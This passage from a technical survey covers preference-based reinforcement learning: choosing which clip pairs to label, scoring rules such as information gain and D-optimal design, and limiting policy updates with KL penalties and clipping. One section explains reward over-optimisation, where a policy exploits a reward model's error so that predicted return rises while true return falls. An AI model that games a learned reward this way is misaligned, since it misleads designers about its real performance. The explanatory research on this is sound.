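One remedy is to show people clips in which something obviously happens. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for robot arms. It draws random pairs of clips from the replay buffer and measures how spread out the gripper's positions are in each clip, so a clip in which the gripper hovers around one spot scores low. It then keeps the 30% of pairs with the most motion.

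It then finds the main line of movement in each clip and compares the two lines:

d = v₀ · v₁

Here v₀ and v₁ are arrows of length one along those lines. The score d is 1 if the arrows are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. SENIOR shows the rater the pairs with the lowest d. It finds the lines using principal component analysis, which gives an axis without a direction. Unless the software adds a rule for which way each arrow points, d can't reliably distinguish reaching for a door from backing away from it.

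SENIOR also gives the robot a bonus for visiting places that are common in the labelled clips but rare in its recent experience. Ni and colleagues added both parts to PEBBLE and to MRN, a related method that adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting Q-function predicts the labels. They tested both combinations on six simulated tasks, with 250 or 1,000 labels per task.

| Method | Average success after 500,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
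|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| PEBBLE with SENIOR | 76% | 86% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| MRN with SENIOR | 88% | 97% |
| QPA | 45% | 53% |

On a task where the arm locks a door, MRN with SENIOR succeeded almost every time with 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. Adding only SENIOR's pair selection or only its exploration bonus also improved on MRN. Pair selection helped more with locking the door and the bonus helped more with pressing a handle, so better pairs explain only part of the gains in the table.

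SENIOR's gains in these tests don't come from easier questions either. A perfect simulated teacher answered every question, and it could label a motionless pair as easily as any other. The selected clips must have helped for another reason, perhaps because a moving gripper is more likely to be doing something relevant to the task. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong, performance dropped sharply, so SENIOR might help even more with people if it leads them to make fewer mistakes. But preferring motion could also leave gaps, because a robot may need to hold a handle still or stop at the right moment, and SENIOR will rarely ask people about either.

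### Asking which pair is easier

The designer can ask people which pairs are easy to compare instead of guessing. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind DUO, proposes a *distinguishability query*, in which the rater sees two pairs at once. The rater says which pair is easier to tell apart, then gives a preference only for that pair.

An ordinary label shows which clip someone prefers but not how strongly. The first answer gives some information about strength, because if one pair is easier to compare than another, the difference in return between its two clips is probably larger.

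The designer in the earlier example doesn't know whether the Walker's speed or its smoothness matters more, with weights of 3 and 1 or the reverse. The clips in one pair differ by one unit of speed, and those in another differ by one unit of smoothness. Ordinary labels on both pairs give less than 0.15 bits in total about the trade-off, because people usually prefer the faster Walker and the smoother Walker whichever matters more. The designer can learn more by asking which pair is easier to compare. If speed has the larger weight, the speed pair should be easier, because its clips have a larger gap in reward. If the rater's choice of the easier pair follows a logistic curve in the difference between the two gaps, the rater picks the pair with the larger gap 88% of the time, and this answer alone gives 0.47 bits. A label on a pair that sets speed directly against smoothness gives the same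 amount, but it requires clips in which the two conflict.

This extra information takes more work from the rater, who has to watch four clips. How easy a pair is to compare may also depend on things other than the strength of the preference. If a camera angle hides small stumbles, people may find the speed pair easier even though they care more about smoothness, and the reward model would wrongly give speed more weight than smoothness.

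Feng and colleagues developed a way of choosing these double questions that balances how informative they are against how easy they are to answer. They report faster learning and more user-friendly questions in simulated tasks, with particular benefits in classical control problems, where the strength of a preference is critical. Strength matters when choosing between a gait that is always mediocre and one that is usually excellent but sometimes ends in a fall, because the choice depends on how much better or worse each outcome is, not only on how the outcomes rank.

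### Comparing groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lets one answer cover many clips. Its software sorts up to about 200 behaviours into a tree of similar groups and shows it as a circular chart. The user selects two groups, watches their clips side by side, removes any that don't belong, and says which group is better. Grey lines on the chart suggest groups for which the reward models' predictions disagree.

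The program then pairs members of the two groups so that every clip appears at least once. For example, groups of five and eight clips produce eight labels out of 40 possible pairings. When the researchers used every possible pairing, the policies often got stuck in poor behaviour. The eight labels are less independent than eight separate answers, because a wrong judgement about the groups affects all of them.

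Ten reinforcement learning practitioners trained a one-legged Hopper with both interfaces, spending 21 minutes on feedback with each.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, compared with pairs | – | 87% more |
| Labels that contradict the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |

Groups led to a better policy than pairs in seven of the ten sessions, but the difference in average return was not statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more efficient and useful, but harder to use. The participant who trained the study's best policy, using groups, still described pairs as less mentally demanding.

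In six simulated tasks, the researchers tested pairs, groups suggested by the reward models, and groups that a simulated user chose by exploring the behaviours. When each method used all the labels its comparisons produced, both kinds of groups did better on average than pairs. With the same number of labels for all three, the suggested groups did significantly worse than pairs. Their earlier advantage therefore seems to have come from producing more labels, each of which was worth less than a label from a pair.

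The groups chosen by exploring still did best when the number of labels was equal, though their lead over pairs was not quite statistically significant. This simulated user chose groups by their true average returns, spreading its comparisons evenly from bad behaviour to good. A person can only approximate this by watching clips, so the simulation probably overstates the benefit of exploring.

### Easy for the rater or already known

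People answer easy pairs quickly and accurately, and several of these methods were designed to find them. But the designer may already know the answer to an easy question. The groupwise paper gives an example from the start of training, when a robot learning to walk mostly falls over. If people only make the obvious judgement that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot learns to stand still. They also need to make less obvious comparisons, such as between crawling forward and lying still.

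The comparison between crawling and lying still is easy for a person, and it is useful because the reward model can't yet predict the answer. A designer should therefore look for questions that are easy for the rater but uncertain for the model. Mutual information, which leaves out the rater's own randomness, favours such questions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) also finds that choosing pairs this way helps produce easier questions. The calculation works only if the model of the rater is realistic. If that model assumes people can see torque, it will treat a pair that differs only in torque as easy.

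Rules based on motion or visible difference have the opposite weakness, since they don't account for what the reward model has already learned. This problem grows as the Walker's recent runs become more alike, because a rule that requires obvious differences will increasingly pair an old fall with a recent walk.

The designer can sometimes make a hard pair easier to judge by lengthening the clips instead of replacing the pair. Two Walkers whose speeds differ by half a centimetre per step are only 25 centimetres apart after 50 steps, and raters pick the faster one 56% of the time. After 400 steps they are 2 metres apart, and if raters judge by the total distance, they pick the faster one 88% of the time.

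## Selecting which candidate pairs to label

There are far more pairs than people can label. A thousand stored clips make 499,500 pairs, while the Walker's budget covers 700. Most methods score each pair in the candidate pool, send the highest-scoring pairs to a rater, refit the reward model and score the pool again. DUO and PoLiCER first narrow the pool to behaviour that the current policy is likely to produce, but the designer still needs a way to rank the remaining pairs.

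### Scores for a single pair

*Random choice* gives every candidate pair the same chance of being labeled. It needs no reward model, so a bad model can't skew the selection. It works badly when the pool is full of pairs with obvious answers. If 90% of the pairs compare a fall with a walk, about 90% of the labels will only confirm that walking is better.

The other scores in this group use several plausible reward models, such as the members of an ensemble. Let p₁ to p_M be the probabilities these M models assign to the rater preferring the first clip, and let p̄ be their average.

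*Predictive entropy* is H(p̄), the entropy of the answer. It is highest when the average prediction is 50%, so a pair made of the same clip twice gets the best possible score. Shen and colleagues also describe the opposite rule, which picks the pair with the largest difference in predicted reward. That rule lets raters check the clips with the highest predicted rewards, and they may notice that one of those predictions is too high. But the model could already predict most of their answers.

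*Disagreement* is the spread of the separate predictions, for example their variance:

((p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²) / M

A pair that shows the same clip twice now scores zero, because every model predicts 50%. Zhou and Biyik use a cruder version that first turns each prediction into a vote for one side. Predictions of 45% and 55% then count as complete disagreement, although both models expect the rater's choice to be nearly random. Using the variance of the predictions is also flawed, though less obviously, because it gives the same score to predictions of 50% and 60% as to predictions of 89% and 99%, even though the second difference takes fewer labels to detect.

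*Volume removal* is the score that Sadigh and colleagues used for their simulated car. As *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) explains, a noisy answer doesn't eliminate any reward completely and only makes some less plausible. If the rater picks the first clip, the method multiplies each reward's plausibility by the probability that this reward gave to the answer. A share p̄ of the total remains, so 1 − p̄ disappears. If the rater picks the second clip, p̄ disappears. The expected share removed is

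p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

The volume removal objective depends only on p̄ and is largest at 50%, so it ranks two-clip questions exactly as predictive entropy does. *Asking Easy Questions* proves that showing the same trajectory twice maximises it. In the paper's example, a robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be best. Under volume removal, the robot would ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but the question is nearly impossible to answer. Volume removal still worked well in earlier studies because, according to the paper, the search for the best pair usually got stuck on a reasonable question before it found a pair of identical trajectories.

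*Information gain* is the mutual information between the answer and the reward:

H(p̄) − (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)) / M

Subtracting the rater's own indecision gives two identical clips the lowest possible score. The table compares the scores for two equally plausible reward models, and its disagreement columns give standard deviations.

| Predictions | Predictive entropy | Volume removal | Disagreement in votes | Disagreement in predictions | Information gain, bits |
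|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.62 and 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Entropy and volume removal give the useless first row the same score as the excellent last one. Disagreement in predictions scores both correctly, but it ranks the row with 0.30 and 0.70 above the row with 0.62 and 0.98, which would provide more information. DUO's filter would drop the row with 0.62 and 0.98.

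Information gain underrates useful pairs when the plausible models all make the same mistake. Suppose that in every labelled pair so far, the faster Walker also leaned further forward. All the models may then learn to favor leaning, and predict a 95% chance that a person would prefer a Walker that leans forward without moving to one that walks upright. Because the models agree, the pair's score is close to zero, although labelling it would probably expose the error. Selecting pairs by disagreement would also miss this one, but random selection could still pick it.

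### How the scores compare in tests

*Asking Easy Questions* compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: a simple mathematical system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. Each method chose from 500,000 pairs and was tested on 100 simulated users with random tastes. Information gain learned the users' reward weights faster on all four tasks. The users also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions than to those chosen by volume removal, and slightly fewer than to random questions.

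In some of the tests, the simulated users could also answer "About Equal". Under the paper's model, they gave this answer 46% of the time when two returns were equal and 4% when the gap was 4. This option helped volume removal, because showing the same trajectory twice was no longer the best question by its criterion, but learning was still faster with information gain.

The researchers then tested 15 people on the car and tossing tasks and 12 on a real robot arm. Everyone answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the car and tossing tasks, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the two options apart. At the end, they preferred the behaviour from the reward learned through information gain. This is direct evidence from people, though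 the rewards were weighted sums of a few features.

The same paper gives a rule for when to stop. The designer assigns each question a penalty, such as the time it takes, and subtracts this from its information gain. The designer stops when the result is negative for every question. Later questions can't make up the loss, because a question never becomes more informative on average as the designer learns more. The penalty can also favour questions that are easy to interpret. In one version, it is smaller for pairs whose two trajectories differ mainly in a single feature.

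Zhou and Biyik tested information gain on neural reward models in 12 simulated control tasks. They compared five ways of representing uncertainty about the reward model, including an ensemble of five networks and their own method, which keeps a probability distribution over 200 directions in which a network's weights can vary. Each method started with eight labels and then chose 60 more pairs to label from a pool of 150,000. The simulated teacher answered roughly 5–15% of questions incorrectly.

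Information gain was the only score with which all five methods did about as well as random choice or better, but its benefit varied a lot. The ensemble gained most, improving by 0.12 on a normalised measure of how quickly it learned to predict the answers. Zhou and Biyik's own method learned fastest or tied for fastest, but choosing pairs by information gain improved it by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant. Choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy did not beat random choice for either their method or its closest rival. A good representation of uncertainty may therefore matter more than the score that uses it. Tests with language models, such as those in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), also cast doubt on how much active selection adds.

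### Choosing directions that earlier labels missed

*Optimal design* comes from the statistics of planning experiments. Instead of comparing the predictions of several models, it keeps track of how well earlier labels cover each direction in which two trajectories can differ. For a linear reward model, where the return gap w·x combines the weights w with the feature difference x, the matrix

V = λI + sum of x xᵀ over the labelled pairs

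records this coverage. The small constant λ keeps V invertible before there are enough labels.

The plausible values of w form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det(V). *D-optimal design* (D for determinant) minimizes this volume by maximizing det(V). The greedy version repeatedly adds the pair that increases det(V) most.

The increase has a simple formula. Stretch the coordinates so that V becomes the identity matrix, whose determinant is 1. The feature difference x becomes u = V^(−1/2)x. Adding u uᵀ to the identity matrix multiplies lengths along u by 1 + |u|² and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged, so the determinant becomes 1 + |u|². Since |u|² = xᵀV⁻¹x, in the original coordinates

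det(V + x xᵀ) = det(V) · (1 + xᵀV⁻¹x)

The greedy rule therefore picks the pair with the largest xᵀV⁻¹x. This quantity is roughly proportional to the variance of the estimated return gap, so the rule tends to pick the pair whose gap is least certain.

For example, suppose the Walker's two features are distance and uprightness, and V = diag(10, 1), meaning that earlier labels tested distance much more thoroughly. The three candidate pairs are (1, 0), where the first Walker only gets further; (0, 1), where it is only more upright; and (1, 1), where it gets further and is more upright. The rater's true weights are (4, 0), so only distance matters to the rater.

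| Candidate x | xᵀV⁻¹x | det(V) after adding it | P(first preferred) | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) · xᵀV⁻¹x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 11 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| (1, 1) | 1.10 | 21 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

The unweighted rule picks (1, 1), although its answer is about 98% certain. It ignores how predictable an answer is, so it always picks the larger of two feature differences in the same direction. The last column multiplies each candidate's contribution x xᵀ by p(1 − p), which gives the label's Fisher information. The weighted rule picks (0, 1), whose answer will show how much uprightness matters.

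The designer doesn't know the true weights and has to estimate them. If the estimate is (4, −2) instead of (4, 0), the weighted scores of (0, 1) and (1, 1) become 0.105 and 0.115, and the rule picks (1, 1) again. Weighting may therefore help little early in training, when estimates are poor.

The final layer of a neural reward model computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and Shen and colleagues treat those outputs as the features. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets of language-model responses, using three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The design weighted by Fisher information performed best and was the most stable. But the features change when the network learns from new labels, so V describes coverage only for the current network.

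### Why a batch needs variety

Raters usually answer a batch of questions before the reward model learns from any of them. If the designer takes the ten highest-scoring pairs from a large pool, those pairs may be nearly identical to one another.

Ten copies of the pair with predictions of 0.10 and 0.90 can't give more than 1 bit in total, because there are only two rewards to tell apart, but their separate scores add up to 5.3 bits. *BatchBALD*, one of the rules that Shen and colleagues tested, avoids this overcounting by calculating the information that all the answers in a batch provide together.

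D-optimal design avoids redundant pairs with a simpler calculation. After the designer adds (1, 1) to V, the score of another copy drops from 1.10 to 0.52. In general, adding a pair with score s lowers the score of another copy to s / (1 + s). The unweighted update uses only the feature differences, so the designer can assemble a whole batch before anyone answers a question. With the weighted version, the designer can do the same by keeping the estimates of p fixed until the answers arrive.

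Finding the best batch in a large pool is impractical because there are so many combinations. Shen and colleagues approximate the best batch by starting with every candidate included and calculating how fast the determinant would fall as each one's weight decreased. They then keep the candidates with the steepest falls. This method is fast, but it can select two copies of the same unusual pair because both get the same score.

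A synthetic test by Zhao and Jun shows that lack of variety can also hurt a method that chooses pairs one at a time. The test had 100 pairs with 15 features, and 40 of the pairs were near-ties that differed mainly along one shared direction. A rule that always picked the pair with the smallest estimated gap used most of its labels on those 40. Its labels yielded little information about the other directions, and by 20,000 labels it had confidently settled far fewer pairs than the other methods. DUO's clustering addresses the same problem.

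### Sampling a reward, then choosing labels by design

All of these scores need a pool that contains useful pairs. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine a way of generating pairs with a way of choosing among them. Their basic method repeats five steps:

1. Fit the reward weights to all the labels so far.
2. Sample a plausible set of weights from a normal distribution around this estimate, with more variation in directions that V covers poorly.
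3. Train a policy on the sampled reward.
4. Run this policy and the previous round's policy once each.
5. Ask the rater to compare the two trajectories, and add their feature difference to V.

The random sample makes the robot explore. If earlier labels give little information about uprightness, some samples will assign it a high reward and others will penalise it, so successive policies will differ in how upright they are. Unlike PSPL, the method needs only one new policy in each round, because it compares that policy with the previous one.

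The basic method needs a person to answer after every round, even when the answer is obvious. The batched version keeps sampling rewards and recording pairs without asking for labels. It compares each new policy with the policy trained on the current best estimate. It stops collecting pairs when labelling all of them would increase the determinant by a set factor, such as two. Greedy D-optimal design then chooses which pairs to label, and stops as soon as they raise the determinant as much as labelling the whole batch once would.

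Suppose V is again diag(10, 1) and the batch has five pairs with difference (1, 0) and two with difference (0, 1). Labelling all seven once would raise the determinant to 15 × 3 = 45. Labelling only the last two pairs, twice each, would raise it to 10 × 5 = 50 with four labels instead of seven. The repeat labels should come from different people.

Greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in log det(V). But it uses the unweighted determinant, so in the earlier example it would still pick the pair whose answer is 98% certain. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues chose the unweighted version because V and its inverse are quick to update, and because weighting would not stop predictable answers from weakening their guarantee.

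The guarantee rests on three assumptions. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any sampled reward. The *regret* in a round is how far the two policies' expected returns fall below the best possible, averaged over the two. With high probability, the total regret over T rounds is at most a constant times

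√(κ d³ T · log³(dT/δ))

where d is the number of features and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The factor κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), and it is large when some answers are nearly certain. If return gaps never exceed 4, κ is about 57, but if they can reach 10, it is about 22,000.

Total regret grows with √T, where T is the number of rounds, so quadrupling T halves the average regret per round. The batched version has the same bound up to a constant factor, and its number of labelling sessions grows only with the logarithm of T. However, design isn't guaranteed to save labels, because some problems require a number of labels proportional to T.

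Another variant samples rewards around zero instead of around the estimate, so it explores without trying to perform well during training. The shortfall of its final policy is at most about √(κd³/T), ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten features and κ = 57, this expression falls to 1 only after 57,000 rounds. A designer can therefore use the bound to see how the method scales, but not to decide how many labels to buy.

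The experiments used far fewer labels. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues trained a policy for 30 rounds to balance a pole on a simulated cart, and repeated the experiment ten times. In each round they compared five pairs of trajectories from the two policies, so each run used at most 150 labels. The basic method, the batched version without design and the batched version with design all performed about as well as training on the true reward, which used 4.9 million reward values. The version with design reached the highest return and needed the fewest labels.

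This is encouraging, but balancing a pole is one of the easiest control tasks, and a program supplied the preferences. The experiments also didn't include weighted design, so they don't show how many labels the unweighted rule wasted on pairs with predictable answers.

### Pairs whose preferred side is still in doubt

D-optimal design tries to estimate all the weights well. Zhao and Jun's aim, predicting the preferred side of every pair, requires only the sign of each return gap. Their design spreads labels over the pool to minimise the largest value of

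(uncertainty of the estimated gap) / |true gap|

An error of 1 won't change the sign of a gap of 3 but can flip the sign of a gap of 0.1. The true gaps are unknown, so the full algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the gaps, drops pairs whose sign is already clear, and requires greater precision on the rest. At the end it collects new labels for all the selected pairs, because its guarantee holds only if earlier answers don't influence which labels go into the final estimate.

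With high probability, the resulting model gets every sign right. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels any method needs for this guarantee. If no gap exceeds 4, the main term in their method's label count is within a factor of about 7 of that bound, ignoring logarithmic factors.

They also give a simpler greedy rule, which labels the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|

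This is how much the confidence interval still has to shrink before it excludes zero.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or falling | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Running or running slightly faster | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Running or hopping | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

A rule based only on uncertainty would pick running versus falling, although running is clearly better. A rule based on the smallest gap would pick the two runs. The greedy rule picks running versus hopping, where the interval for the gap is wide and still includes zero. In the example with V = diag(10, 1), the greedy rule and weighted D-optimal design would both pick (0, 1).

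This rule can go wrong when two different clips are exactly equally good. Their true gap is zero, so more labels shrink the interval, but there is no correct side of zero to find. The theory avoids this case by assuming the pool contains no exact ties.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two language-model responses. They converted the responses into features with a frozen language model, trained only a final linear layer, and selected 50 pairs to label at a time. Over 50 runs, the model predicted held-out preferences more accurately when trained on pairs chosen by their rule than by any of five alternatives, including random choice.

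D-optimal design did well early on but then improved little. Choosing the smallest estimated gap started slowly but eventually became about as accurate as the greedy rule. The greedy rule combines the two signals, which probably explains why it did well throughout. Zhao and Jun say D-optimal design slowed down because it ignores the answers, but their formula for it includes p(1 − p), which depends on the answers.

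They also used the reward models to choose the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models scored the chosen responses. Those chosen under the greedy rule scored higher on average than those chosen under any of the five alternatives at three labelling budgets. The advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Choosing among eight finished responses is also a milder test of a reward model than training a policy on it, because the policy can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

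### What a policy gains from settling a near-tie

Zhao and Jun leave open how their reward models would affect a language model trained on them. For a policy, the size of the gap in expected return between two options matters as well as its sign. Suppose the designer has to choose between two gaits and has no idea which is better. Choosing at random loses half the gap on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, identifying the better gait takes about 28 labels when the gap is 1, and raises expected return by about 0.5. When the gap is 0.1, it takes about 2,400 labels and raises expected return by about 0.05, so the gain per label is more than 800 times smaller.

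Weighted D-optimal design can also use too many labels on near-ties. If the estimated weights stay at (4, 0), it will pick (0, 1) more than 500 times in a row. After the first 60 labels, the standard error of the weight on uprightness is already about 0.25, which is small compared with the weight of 4 on distance. The remaining labels make the uprightness estimate more precise, but the added precision is unlikely to change what the Walker does.

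Some near-ties matter because small advantages can add up. A gap of 0.1 over a 50-step clip becomes a gap of 2 over a 1,000-step run if one gait keeps its advantage throughout. Training can also magnify a small difference. Lengthening a stride by one centimetre hardly changes the return, but whether the return rises or falls determines whether the next thousand updates lengthen or shorten the stride.

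Even then, the designer doesn't have to settle that particular pair. They can test the same preference with a larger gap by comparing strides that differ by ten centimetres. If this raises the gap from 0.1 to 1, each label carries about 80 times as much Fisher information about the value of a longer stride. This works only if people still prefer longer strides across the wider range, which is less likely when the Walker is already close to its best stride.

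The little evidence on trained policies suggests that small improvements in the reward model often don't improve the policy. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on recorded behaviour using the reward models from all five of their methods. The reward models differed in accuracy, but the policies had similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. Training on recorded behaviour may hide some reward model errors, though, because the algorithm discourages actions that are rare in the recordings, which are the ones a reward model is most likely to get wrong.

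*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) proposes a compromise between refining and exploring, controlled by a setting α. Raising α from 0 to 1 shifts the emphasis from comparisons with the most uncertain outcome to comparisons among strong candidates. With a high α, the Walker's designer would label a near-tie between two good gaits before a near-tie between two kinds of fall.

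## Updating the policy through a learned reward

Once people have labelled the chosen pairs, the designer has to decide how far their answers should change the policy. The usual route repeats four steps:

1. Fit the reward model to all the labels so far by *maximum likelihood*, which means finding the parameters that give the observed answers the highest probability.
2. Estimate how much better or worse each action is than what the policy would normally do.
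3. Make the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. Run the new policy and collect labels on some of its behaviour.

The quantity in the second step is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the predicted return if the policy takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take in that state. If the predicted return for a Walker in mid-stride is 5.0 on average and 5.6 after a longer step, the longer step has an advantage, Q − V, of 0.6. The labels can't show whether the learned reward includes a constant bonus per step, but when runs have a fixed length, such a bonus raises Q and V equally and so doesn't affect the update.

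### When the reward changes during training

Each new batch of labels changes the reward model. Algorithms that reuse old experience store each step with its predicted reward, so their stored rewards become outdated. Suppose an early model gave the Walker +1 for leaning forward and the current one gives it −1. If half the stored steps still have the old reward, the Q-function is trained on rewards for leaning that average to zero.

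Earlier preference-based methods avoided training on outdated rewards by using on-policy algorithms, which keep no old data. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) has a simpler solution. It recomputes the predicted reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. This takes some computing time but requires no new labels or interaction with the environment.

Relabelling clearly improved the results on a four-legged robot with 1,400 labels. PEBBLE also has the robot look for unfamiliar states before labelling begins, which improved the results further. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE performed as well on three locomotion tasks as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 of their own labels, while Christiano and colleagues had used 900. But relabelling doesn't remove what the Q-function has already learned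 from the old rewards. PoLiCER uses resets to address this.

### How an early error grows

A reward model overestimates the reward for some behaviours and underestimates it for others. Training makes behaviours with a high predicted reward more common, so the policy moves towards the overestimated ones and produces them more often than the underestimated ones.

Suppose the Walker can either walk, with a true return of 3, or lunge, with a true return of 2. The reward model is right about walking but gives lunging a 5. At first the Walker lunges in only 1% of runs, so the mistake barely affects the model's average accuracy. If each update multiplies the odds of lunging by 7.4, this happens:

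| Updates | Runs with a lunge | Average predicted return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.02 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 7% | 3.14 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 36% | 3.71 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 80% | 4.61 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 97% | 4.94 | 2.03 |

The predicted return rises at every update while the true return falls, so a designer who watches only the predicted return will think training is going well. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in language models in 2023 and found that the true reward first rose with the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point, then levelled off or fell.

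New labels can stop the process if they arrive in time. A random sample of twenty runs from the original policy has an 18% chance of including at least one lunge, and after one update the chance is 76%. A labelling session at that point would probably catch the error while lunges are still rare. After all four updates without new labels, the policy hardly walks any more.

### Limiting the size of an update

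The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, measures how far a policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref in a given state:

KL = sum over actions a of π(a) log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. A *KL penalty* subtracts a multiple of it from the training objective, which becomes

expected estimated reward − KL / η

A larger η makes the penalty weaker and allows bigger changes.

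*Clipping* limits the update in a different way. It comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. Let ρ be the new probability of a recorded action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A)

where clip(…) replaces ρ with the nearest value between 1 − c and 1 + c, and c is typically 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage, PPO gains nothing by raising its probability more than 20%. An action that the policy takes half the time has no reason to go above 60%, and one that it takes 1% of the time has no reason to go above 1.2%. For a negative advantage, the incentive ends once the probability has fallen by 20%.

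Clipping removes the incentive for a larger change but doesn't prevent one, because adjusting the network for one state also alters its behaviour in others. It also measures each change from the policy that collected the latest data, so changes can accumulate. Ten rounds of 20% growth can raise an action's probability from 1% to about 6%. A KL penalty measured from a fixed reference policy limits the total change, and language-model training often uses both methods.

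PEBBLE's learning algorithm uses neither restraint. Its bonus for random actions is equivalent to a KL penalty measured from a policy that picks every action with equal probability. The bonus keeps the policy's actions somewhat varied but doesn't limit how much the policy changes from one update to the next.

With the KL penalty, we can work out the best new policy for a single state exactly. Let r̂(a) be the estimated reward of action a, and use the old policy as the reference. We want to maximise

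sum of π(a) r̂(a) − (1/η) · sum of π(a) log(π(a) / π_old(a))

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier m for that constraint and setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

r̂(a) − (1/η)(log(π(a) / π_old(a)) + 1) − m = 0

Rearranged, log(π(a) / π_old(a)) equals η r̂(a) minus a constant that is the same for every action. Therefore

new policy ∝ old policy × exp(η × estimated reward)

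The lunging example used this update with η = 1. Lunging had an estimated lead of 2, so the update multiplied its odds by e², or about 7.4. If the penalty had always measured the change from the original policy, the share of lunges would have stayed at 7%. In tasks with many steps, the estimated advantage replaces r̂.

### When the estimate has the wrong sign

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the reward model scores one of them 1 higher than the other. The update raises that action's probability to 1 / (1 + exp(−η)). The table also shows how the true return changes if the estimated difference is correct, and if the true difference is 1 in the opposite direction.

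| η | Probability of the favoured action | KL from the old policy | Change in true return, right sign | Change, wrong sign | Random pairs that compare the two actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.005 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | +0.23 | −0.23 | 39% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.50 | +0.45 | −0.45 | 9% |

With η = 0.2, a wrong sign costs little. With η = 3, the policy takes the worse action 95% of the time.

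This alone doesn't prove that small updates are better. If the sign comes from one label on a pair with a true gap of 1, it is right 73% of the time, and the large update gains 0.21 on average while the small one gains only 0.02. The main reason to keep updates small is that it then takes fewer labels to collect evidence that could correct them. After the large update, only 9% of random pairs compare the two actions, so it takes about 110 labels to get ten such comparisons, compared with about 20 after the small update.

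Small steps help only if new evidence arrives between them. Ten updates with η = 0.2 and the same wrong estimate raise the probability of the worse action to 88%.

More labels should allow larger changes, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much larger. In their model of language-model training, the expected gain in true reward is at most

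σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among responses, and p is the probability that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. Raising the budget above log(1 + 2pM) can't raise this limit, because the labels don't contain enough information to use the extra budget. If p is 1%, this threshold is about 2.6 with 600 comparisons and 8.7 with 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons would raise the limit on the gain by only about 84%.

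Aouad and colleagues tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and training smaller reward models on its answers. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M. A curve based on log M itself fitted almost as well, but curves that grew with M or √M fitted far worse. The theory assumes that the designer picks all the pairs in advance, knowing nothing about their rewards. Labels on the policy's own latest behaviour could support larger changes than the formula allows, but the paper leaves that case to future work.

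### Correcting for a known rate of wrong labels

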